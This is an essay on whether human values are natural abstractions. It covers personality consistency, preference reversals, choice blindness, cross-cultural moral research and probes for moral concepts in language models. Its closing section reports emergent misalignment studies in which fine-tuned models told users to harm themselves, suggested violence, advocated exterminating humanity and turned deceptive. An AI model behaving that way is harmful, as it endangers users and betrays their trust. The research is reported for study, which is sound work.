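Looking back on the book, Mischel (2004) wrote that researchers had been wrong to expect people to keep the same rank relative to one another in every situation. He argued that people are consistent in how their behavior varies between situations. For example, one boy may for years lie to teachers but never to friends, while another does the reverse. A measure of average honesty would give both boys the same score and miss the pattern that most distinguishes them.

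### What an average recovers

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person, much as a single question is a poor exam. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* describes his 1979 work, which showed that measures of many kinds of response become more reliable as researchers average them over more occasions.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If k tasks have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their average is

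kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Reliability here means the correlation to expect between this average and the average of k other tasks of the same kind. With r = 0.2, five tasks give 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and thirty give

30(0.2) / (1 + 29(0.2)) = 6/6.8 ≈ 0.88.

Two sets of thirty tasks would therefore rank the children in much the same order, although two single tasks would not. Dropping one of the thirty tasks lowers the reliability only from 0.882 to 0.879, so the average nearly passes the leave-one-out form of the redundancy test. It fails the stronger form, which requires each part to be enough on its own, unless each part is a large batch of tasks.

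The average is much worse at predicting how a child will behave on a single new task. The correlation is √(0.88 × 0.2), or about 0.42, which leaves more than 80% of the variation in that task unexplained. Mischel's and Epstein's figures are compatible because a person's general tendency can be easy to measure and still have only a weak influence on any single act.

Mediation is harder to establish, because the formula uses only the average correlation. A test could have fifteen tasks at school and fifteen at home, with a correlation of 0.41 between tasks in the same place and zero between tasks in different places. The average over all pairs would still be about 0.2, so the formula would again give 0.88. But the children would have two unrelated traits, honesty at school and honesty at home, and an observer who saw only the school tasks would learn nothing about the home ones. Knowing a child's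 overall average wouldn't make the tasks independent either, because two school tasks would still have a correlation of about 0.26.

Hartshorne and May's finding that similar tests agreed more closely suggests that real situations have some specific links of this kind. To find out how strong these links are, researchers would have to compare averages from different settings, such as school and home. Averaging over time only shows whether a person is consistent from one month to the next, as both of Mischel's boys would be.

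### Preferences that depend on the question

Averaging removes errors that vary from one occasion to another, but not a bias that recurs every time. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found such a bias by asking people about the same bets in two ways. One of their pairs was

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
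- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth just under $4 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers came from the same underlying values, students should have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 of them put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

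Careless answers can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled students who had consistent preferences but sometimes made mistakes, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet. To fit the data from the three experiments, p(1 − p) would have to be between 0.27 and 0.32, but it can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is 0.5. Even if p were 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common, but in the first experiment students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

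The reversals continued when Lichtenstein and Slovic let 14 students play for real money and reconsider their answers twice. One student they interviewed had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, buy that back for 400, and start again with a profit of 150. Of 11 students the researchers pressed about their reversals, six soon changed an answer, three did so only after hearing about this kind of trade, and two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals in Las Vegas too, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

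They argue that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. An observer who knew this could predict both answers, so the reversals are compatible with stable values plus a known effect of the question. But the observer would face the same problem as the assistant choosing between fruit and cake, because they couldn't tell from the answers whether the choice or the price reflects what the student really wants.

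The two bets in each pair also had nearly the same expected value, so the experiments show that the question people are asked can change which of two similarly valuable bets they prefer, but not that it can make them prefer a bad bet to a good one. Still, the students didn't think they were indifferent. On a scale from 1 for a slight preference to 4 for a very strong one, they rated their preferences at 2.9 on average, and the average was just as high for preferences they later reversed.

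### Defending an opinion one never gave

Moral opinions might be firmer than preferences between gambles. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this by asking 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When a participant turned the page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

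People failed to correct just over half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original views judged that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed more often when they had given extreme ratings, but they still missed 31% of those reversals. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing than the rest.

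One interpretation is that people construct many of their moral opinions when asked, partly from what they seem to have said already. But people may also notice a switch and not mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs, and sometimes showed them the rejected one as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers later asked which photographs had been switched, participants identified more than 80% of the switches they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils had also widened when they saw those switches, as pupils do when people are surprised. Some participants had assumed that the switches were part of the experiment.

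If the people in the park were also playing along, their arguments show that they could defend either side, and their values may not have changed. But Grassi and colleagues didn't test moral opinions, and in a second experiment with faces, participants later identified only 29% of the switches they hadn't mentioned. Hall and colleagues also asked their participants afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong and counted anyone who said yes as having noticed.

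### Stability over years

People may change their answers to single questions while their broader priorities stay much the same. In longitudinal studies, researchers ask the same people, years apart, how much they care about things like security, achievement and helping others, often with a questionnaire that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), for example, followed several thousand adults in New Zealand for three years and found that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. Someone who cared more about security than most at the start usually still did at the end. People can keep these relative positions even if everyone becomes more or less concerned about security.

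Some political beliefs also resist deliberate attempts to change them. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one’s political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, 40 people read arguments against things they believed. On average, the strength of their political beliefs fell by 0.31 points and that of their non-political beliefs by 1.28. About seven weeks later, their political beliefs were only 0.20 points weaker than at the start.

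The Spearman–Brown formula explains how single answers can be unreliable while overall scores are stable, because a score for a basic value averages several answers. But stable scores are mainly evidence of stability over time, since someone who fills in the same questionnaire twice is in nearly the same situation both times. She also has to sum up her own life to answer the questions, so a stable score may partly reflect a stable picture of herself. Stable scores are consistent with both the stable-variable view and shard theory, because shards can also last for years.

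### A common cause or a network

Even if a person's attitudes go together across situations, there may be no single variable that causes them. In network models, which *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) contrasts with common-cause models, the attitudes affect one another directly. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, use depression as an example. Bad sleep can make someone tired, and tiredness can make it hard to concentrate, without a hidden condition that produces all three symptoms. Likewise, someone who gives up meat for her health may make vegetarian friends and then come to oppose hunting.

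The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart using surveys. Suppose researchers ask people whether it is wrong to dodge a train fare, to lie on a job application and to keep a lost wallet. 35% of respondents condemn all three, 35% excuse all three, and each of the six mixed patterns of answers comes from 5%. Two explanations fit these figures exactly.

In the first case, half of the people are strict and half are lenient, and on each question a person independently follows her general leaning with probability 0.887. The share who condemn all three is ½(0.887³ + 0.113³), or 35%. In the second case, nobody has a general leaning. Instead, holding one opinion makes a person more likely to hold matching opinions on the other two questions, by just enough that each unanimous pattern is seven times as common as each mixed one. This also gives 35% for each unanimous pattern and 5% for each mixed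 one, so a larger survey would not help distinguish the two cases.

Kruis and Maris showed that the match extends to a large family of networks, known as Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets. In the simplest case, each attitude xᵢ is either +1 or −1, and every attitude pulls equally on every other. Leaving aside each attitude's own bias, the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(S²/2), where S is the sum of the attitudes. A standard identity, which the mathematician Mark Kac applied to this model, rewrites that expression as

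exp(S²/2) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(Sθ − θ²/2) dθ.

Because S is a sum, exp(Sθ) is the product exp(x₁θ) × … × exp(xₙθ), with one factor for each attitude. The attitudes are therefore independent of one another once θ is known. This makes θ a latent variable that passes the mediation test exactly, even though the original model had no hidden variable. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) argues that this calls for a very different interpretation of familiar latent-variable models.

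If some attitudes influence each other more strongly than others do, the matching model may need several latent variables, up to one for each attitude. Researchers can use correlations to check how many it needs, but not to tell whether any of those variables is a cause. Kruis and Maris add a third possibility, that the way researchers find people creates the correlations. If people join political parties mainly when their opinions happen to line up, a survey of party members will find correlated opinions even if the opinions are independent in the whole population.

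A network therefore doesn't rule out a natural latent, because the tests concern what an observer can infer, whatever the cause. If a large network is so tightly connected that most of its attitudes align, an observer can learn its overall leaning from any large part of it, and representing that leaning would help a system trained to predict people. The two models make different predictions about what happens when someone changes one of the attitudes.

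### Changing one attitude

In the survey example, half the people condemn fare-dodging. Suppose researchers could make everyone condemn it without directly affecting anything else. If a general leaning causes the answers, the share who condemn lying on job applications should stay at 50%, because changing one effect of a common cause doesn't change the others. If the opinions influence each other, as in the network, the share should rise to 80%.

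Choice-blindness studies of voters come close to this experiment. Before the 2010 Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered an average of 6.8 of each participant's 12 policy answers so that the totals favoured the other side. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. On a 100-millimetre scale, their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the side the totals favoured, compared with 1.7 in a control group. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other.

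Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, got a different result before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants interviewed in person missed 60% of the alterations they had to explain, but none of the 56 changed their choice of candidate. In an online version that about 3,100 people completed, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group. That difference could easily be chance. Some in-person participants said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what they cared about.

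Neither result settles the question, because the researchers also told participants which side their answers favoured. The Swedish voters may have been responding to that message, without one opinion directly influencing another. Voting intention is also a poor outcome to measure, since people may decide how to vote based on their opinions under either model.

A better experiment would change one opinion, give no summary, and then measure other opinions that nobody had discussed, both immediately and some weeks later. The researchers would first use a survey to predict which opinions should move if the network model is right. They would also need to change the first opinion narrowly, for example with new evidence that fare-dodging has led a city to cancel its night trains. A general sermon about honesty could make people stricter overall, which would shift all their opinions even if none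 of them affected the others.

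## How far moral judgement agrees across cultures

If a single natural latent lies behind human moral judgement, an observer should be able to learn it from some cultures and recognize it in the others. Lifelong stability in one person's values wouldn't be enough, because an observer could still learn little from them about people who grew up elsewhere. Mackie took the variation between moral codes as evidence against objective values, but he didn't measure how large it was. Anthropologists and psychologists have since tried to measure it, and how much agreement they find depends heavily on what they ask.

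### Seven virtues in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested whether people everywhere approve of the seven kinds of behaviour that Curry's theory counts as cooperative, such as helping relatives and returning favours. They used ethnographies, which are anthropologists' accounts of societies they have lived in, from 60 societies chosen to represent the whole world. In 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, they found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

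The study is less conclusive about how common each value is. Respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies and help for family in 78%, but fair division of disputed goods in only 15%. The average society had 4.4 of the seven values. Anthropologists probably left some values unrecorded, since societies with more text in the archive also had more of the values (a correlation of 0.43). The coders also counted praise for sharing as fairness only if the sharing settled or prevented a dispute.

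Two features of the method limit what the 961 cases can show. The coders treated any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a sign of approval, which made approval easier to find than disapproval. They also recorded whether people approved, but not how strongly they approved or what they did when two values conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies differed in whether they put family or the group first, and in whether they put revenge or group solidarity first.

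*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using software to count words associated with each value. It again found most of the seven values in most societies, with only small differences between regions. But the software can't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad", and it often disagreed with the human coders. Of 2,436 paragraphs that people had already coded, the software flagged 579 for family values, but the coders had found family values in only 110 of those. It agreed with the coders on about 80% of the paragraphs, while a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on about 94%.

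The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more informative. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa see no value in fighting and that their heroes are great healers. Alfano and colleagues think that in such apparent counter-examples one cooperative value is competing with another, but the !Kung passage seems more to describe a society that places little value on one of the seven cooperative values.

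### How values fit together

Schwartz, whose questionnaire researchers use to track people's values over time, looked for agreement in how values relate to one another. He asked people how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives and examined which answers went together. He identified ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). These form a rough circle, in which people who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too and give less weight to the values on the opposite side. For example, people who care a lot about power tend to care less about universalism.

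Schwartz first found this pattern in 20 countries, and later studies confirmed it in dozens more, though neighbouring values sometimes merge or change places. So people in very different countries seem to face similar trade-offs. But the circle describes how values relate to each other within a country, so two countries can have the same circle even if one puts security first and the other independence. Many of the samples also consisted of students and schoolteachers, who may be more alike across countries than the general population is.

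Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, sorts moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* used data from 30 societies and found that people's answers fall into the same five groups in Western and non-Western cultures. In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari and others revised the theory's questionnaire using data from 25 populations (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). They split fairness into equality, which means treating everyone alike, and proportionality, which means rewarding people for what they contribute. They also found that the connections between foundations, and which foundations were most influential, varied across populations. *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024)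 points out that the 2023 study reached only people educated enough to answer online.

### How much intentions matter

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies and in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa. In each story, someone stole a bag, hit a person, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions, the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others, the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether it deserved punishment and how it would affect the person's reputation.

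Across all ten societies, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of a one-point harsher rating. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and made no significant overall difference among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. But every society was more lenient when someone struck another person in self-defence or to reach a bucket needed to put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that it would toughen that person up.

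The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the ratings were comparable. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, he pointed out that the Yasawans had given nearly the same mild rating to every act. Perhaps they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story also took place among strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know each other. Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation, and that the study had given up local detail to compare many societies.

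Sperber's first explanation doesn't fit all the data, because the Yasawans did give milder ratings for self-defence and necessity. But each society's rating of, say, accidental or unmotivated theft came from only about 16 people, so the results for individual societies are less reliable than the overall pattern.

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that no known society ignores intentions altogether. They cite *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) on Madagascar, where many people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet the same people will accept an apology and compensation from someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, and call a village assembly to punish someone who does it on purpose. An outsider who asked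 only about incest would wrongly conclude that intentions don't matter in Madagascar.

### Games and dilemmas

Around 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others had people in 15 small-scale societies play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected a low offer. But the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes rejected offers of more than half, possibly because accepting a large gift there creates a burdensome obligation. Offers were generally higher in societies where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation with people outside the family.

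The game measures what people do with a windfall, which may differ from what they think is right, and players may treat it like a familiar situation it resembles. Still, larger societies vary too. *WEIRD*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a later survey of 80,000 people in about 80 countries that found substantial differences in fairness, altruism and reciprocity.

The Moral Machine experiment (2018) collected about 40 million answers from an online quiz about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In most countries, people preferred to spare humans over pets, many people over few, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped countries by the strength of these preferences into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi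 Arabia, than in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America. The participants were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, so they aren't representative of their countries.

In a trolley problem, a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one, for example by diverting the trolley onto a side track or pushing someone off a footbridge. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* found that people in each of 42 countries ranked three such dilemmas in the same order of acceptability. But people in Eastern countries were less willing than people in Western countries to accept the sacrifice.

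### Forty years of divergence

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) studied whether countries' values are becoming more alike, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries about 40 values between 1981 and 2022. Jackson and Medvedev put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how far apart the countries' averages were in each of seven rounds. Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 values. The standard deviation of country averages rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

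Between each country's first survey and its most recent one, the share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Neither population can have changed much genetically in that time, so this divergence must have come from something else, such as wealth, schooling, religion or politics.

However, the standard deviation for a typical value rose by only about 0.024 on the 0-to-1 scale over the whole period. The seven values that diverged most all concern personal freedom or obedience, and they had mostly stopped diverging by the fifth round. Respondents also mainly give verdicts, such as whether divorce is justifiable. Australians and Pakistanis may disagree about divorce even though both care about marriage, children and personal happiness.

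### Opposite verdicts from the same considerations

In a comment on Curry and colleagues' study, the philosopher David Wong describes an old Chinese disagreement. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right when it conflicts with following his father. Both positions are compatible with thinking that family and property matter.

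Suppose two villages care about the same three things and agree on how much reporting the father would help or harm each one. They differ only in how much weight they give to each of the three.

| Consideration | Effect of reporting | Weight in village A | Weight in village B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family loyalty | −4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Respect for property | +3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Peace in the village | +2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

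Multiplying each effect by its weight and adding up gives

- village A: −2.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = −1.3, so the son should keep quiet;
- village B: −1.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = +0.6, so he should report his father.

An ethnographer who used Curry and colleagues' coding method would find that the two villages agree perfectly, because both approve of family loyalty, respect for property and group harmony. Both villages would also condemn a man who steals from his own brother, because the theft harms all three, and any set of non-negative weights therefore gives a negative total.

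This explains much of the difference between the studies. Curry and colleagues examined one consideration at a time, so differences in weight could not affect their main result. In the Moral Machine, people faced conflicts between considerations, where differences in weight matter most. People who use absolute rules don't add up considerations, but two of their rules can still conflict, and then they have to put one first.

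### Who has a claim

Societies also differ in whom their rules protect, so people may respect property without respecting everyone's equally. In their instructions to coders, Curry and colleagues described respect for property as not stealing, "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues found passages describing Bedouin who took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and families on the Pacific island of Wogeo who laughed when their boys stole vegetables from another village. Sperber cites a report that Yasawans find it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.

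Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* that people tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it.

Suppose the sheep in the example belonged to someone in a distant village. Reporting the theft would no longer help keep the peace at home, and village B might give a stranger's property only a quarter of the usual weight. The total would then be −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9, and village B would also want the son to keep quiet. A description of a society's values therefore has to include how much each kind of person counts, as well as the considerations and their weights. The agreement among the 60 societies is mainly about how people should treat relatives, neighbours and leaders, so it is little evidence of what people think they owe strangers.

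### Do broad categories guarantee agreement?

Curry and colleagues may have found agreement because their categories were so broad. Their category of reciprocity includes both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologizes, so a society that demands revenge and one that urges forgiveness would both count as valuing it. Fair division could likewise mean equal shares or shares that depend on how much each person contributed, the distinction that led Atari and others to split fairness in two.

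People within a culture can also disagree about what is fair. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. An ethnographer could truthfully report that both players valued fairness, even though they disagreed about which split was fair.

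Curry and colleagues can answer that societies could have disagreed even about categories this broad. They looked for societies that condemned people for helping relatives or being brave, and found none. They also took the seven categories from game theory beforehand instead of choosing them to fit the ethnographies. But they acknowledge that narrower categories would have appeared less often. For example, nearly all societies recognize property, but they differ in who can own what, including whether one person can own another.

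This answer is convincing but incomplete, because broad categories produce agreement partly by leaving out the details on which people differ. Nobody in 60 societies seems to regard loyalty to family as a vice, which is a real discovery. But knowing that a society values family loyalty wouldn't let an outsider predict whether it expects an injured man's brothers to accept an apology or kill the offender.

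The theory's defenders can also stretch its categories after the fact. The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which don't seem to be about cooperation, and Smith and Kurzban raised the Indian prohibition on killing cows. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual rules may help people cooperate over mates and children, that disposing of corpses is a matter of public health, and that Hindus may regard the cow as family. They present these as hypotheses for future research, but if so many rules can count as cooperation, the theory rules out very little.

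Researchers can avoid this by deriving the categories from the data. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* applies this approach to traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment, because standard theories may not cover everything that people outside the West consider moral. If independent researchers recovered similar categories from such lists, that would be better evidence for natural abstractions than finding categories that a theory had supplied.

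### One human latent or many local ones

The evidence better supports the claim that the inputs to values are natural abstractions than the claim that values themselves are. Anthropologists recognized kinship, property, courage and revenge in societies very unlike their own. People in many countries also responded similarly to the number of lives at stake and to the difference between diverting a trolley and pushing someone in front of it. But because the anthropologists were human too, their success shows that people can learn what matters to other people. It does not show that any good observer would arrive at the same concepts.

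An observer can apply the redundancy test to values themselves by treating each culture as one part. The list of considerations, with a plus or minus sign for each, nearly passes, because an observer could work out almost all of it from any 59 of the 60 societies. The weights on these considerations would fail, because an observer who knew only village A would give the wrong answer about village B.

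However, the weight that societies give to different values may follow a pattern. Curry's theory predicts that people will give more weight to the kinds of cooperation they depend on most. Henrich's finding about markets fits this, as does an analysis cited by Barrett and Saxe, which found that people from societies with tighter kinship were less forgiving of accidents and mistakes. If such relationships are reliable, the natural abstraction might be a rule that links a society's way of life to its moral priorities. But Curry and colleagues did not test the prediction, and Alfano and colleagues found only slight differences between herders, farmers and hunter-gatherers, though their word counts may have been too crude to detect larger ones.

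Mediation would still be a problem. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar wealth tend to have similar values, but also that neighbouring countries have become more alike while values have diverged worldwide. So an observer who knew what all humans have in common and how rich each country was could probably still guess one country's values better by asking people in a neighbouring country.

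## What AI models show about moral concepts

AI models are a different kind of learner from the people in the cross-cultural studies, and researchers can search many models for the same moral concepts. Finding the same concepts in all of them would support the natural abstraction hypothesis, but only to the extent that the models reached those concepts independently, and the models in these studies all learned from human writing.

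### Searching for moral directions

Researchers usually search for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its answers. They give the model sentences that involve the concept and some that don't, and the probe learns which direction in the activations best separates the two groups. They measure how alike two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

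In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes in three open models for six moral foundations, the original five of Moral Foundations Theory (with purity called "sanctity") and liberty. Each probe was trained on 32 moral sentences and 32 neutral ones matched in length, structure and topic. In the main model, the six probe directions had an average cosine of 0.26, which is what one would expect if about a quarter of each direction (by squared length) were common to all six and the rest were unique to it. The directions would be nearly identical if the model represented only whether a sentence was about morality. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013.

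This comparison depends on the matching. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the non-moral concepts with the same set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between their probes rose to 0.53, because all the probes were partly learning to recognize those sentences. Matching removes that effect but not the effect of emotional tone, which many moral sentences share. Emotional but non-moral concepts would have made a better comparison.

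Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people together, will form another. The directions didn't fall into these groups. The test was weak, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the predicted split would rank first by chance one time in ten. But in the main model, it never ranked higher than fourth.

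Another result makes the foundations look less natural. When Reblitz-Richardson had an algorithm cluster a model's activations without giving it the foundations as labels, the clusters hardly matched the foundations (0.03, where 1 is a perfect match). So although the activations contain enough information to tell care from loyalty, that isn't the main way they vary. A probe can find any category a researcher chooses if the information is there, but a natural abstraction is supposed to be a category the learner uses without being given it.

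The directions also depended on the sentences used to derive them. Reblitz-Richardson derived a second set from published vignettes, and the two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations, derived by the same method from the original sentences, had an average cosine of about 0.41. The two care directions, for example, were therefore less alike than directions for two different foundations typically were within the original set. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, because there were only five vignettes per foundation.

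In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for five moral foundations in 14 models from four families. Seven had been trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models that companies had trained further as assistants. They derived a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. They could detect all five foundations in all seven text predictors, so the concepts don't come from companies teaching their assistants to behave well. But the signal was faint. Even for authority, the clearest foundation, a labelled post scored higher than a control post only about 61% of the time in the typical model, compared with 50% for guessing.

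This study didn't find the predicted groups either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 models, whereas in Reblitz-Richardson's main model it paired most consistently with care. The studies used different texts and controls, which may explain the discrepancy. Both found that models distinguish several kinds of moral content, but their results differ on how those kinds are related.

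The evidence is better for Schwartz's circle of values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim et al., 2026) found that the directions for his ten values in one model were arranged roughly as the theory predicts, with benevolence near universalism, for example. But the model's training data probably included descriptions of the theory, so the model may not have learned this arrangement independently.

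### From descriptions to decisions

A probe for curiosity might only detect words such as "curious". To rule this out, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes on abstract explanations of ten values, then applied them to stories and to the reasoning behind decisions. In one story, children find a diary hidden in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models tested, probes responded more strongly to material about the value they were trained to detect than to material about the others.

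This resembles a demanding form of the redundancy test, because explanations, events and decisions are different kinds of material and the value could be recovered from each. However, another language model, GPT-4o, wrote much of the material and scored the explanations, so the probes may partly track GPT-4o's concept of each value. Three other leading models rated the stories much as the probes did, but those models were also trained on human text.

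A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers also try steering, in which they add a direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its answers change. Yu and colleagues found that answers to a moral questionnaire shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. In *BACH-V*, strengthening a value's direction made models more likely to identify that value in an event and to choose the option that matched it.

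Steering had no such effect on whether models judged an abstract passage relevant to a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may act as stable anchors. But nearly all of these passages were plainly relevant or plainly irrelevant, so the judgments had little room to change. The researchers had removed such clear cases from the other two tests.

### When harmful training spreads

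Some evidence comes from an unintended effect of training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and others fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Other researchers have since produced the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, by training models on many kinds of bad advice.

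Writing insecure code and calling for the extermination of humanity have little in common except that both are bad. Fine-tuning the model to do the first also led it to do the second, which suggests that it already had a general concept of bad conduct, and that fine-tuning acted on that concept instead of teaching a narrow habit.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* and found that separate fine-tunes learned the same direction for general misalignment. Models could learn to be harmful on only one topic, but this required an added training penalty on wider changes. The general solution fitted the harmful training data better than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict that narrow training would cause general misalignment.

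It is odd that a generally harmful model should be better even at the narrow task. One possible reason is that a narrow model needs a rule for when to be harmful, and mistakes in applying the rule are expensive. Training typically penalizes a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the answer in the data. Suppose a generally harmful model gives bad medical advice with probability 0.9. A narrow one gives it with probability 0.95 when it recognizes a medical question, but it misses 3% of them and then gives bad advice with probability only 0.01. Their average penalties are

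- general: −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11;
- narrow: 0.97 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.03 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19.

The narrow model does better on 97% of the questions and still has the higher penalty. But current models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so it isn't clear that they would make enough of these mistakes.

### How uniform the spread is

If fine-tuning simply moved models along one line from good to evil, they should all go bad in much the same way. To test this, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training topic. They scored a rise in a behaviour's rate from r to r′ as (r′ − r)/(1 − r), so a rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5.

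The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes are hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, and Ministral also became worse at ordinary tasks. Differences in which behaviours the models showed are more informative. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight standard questions. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Some of these differences may come from comparing different base models, in which the same direction could have different effects.

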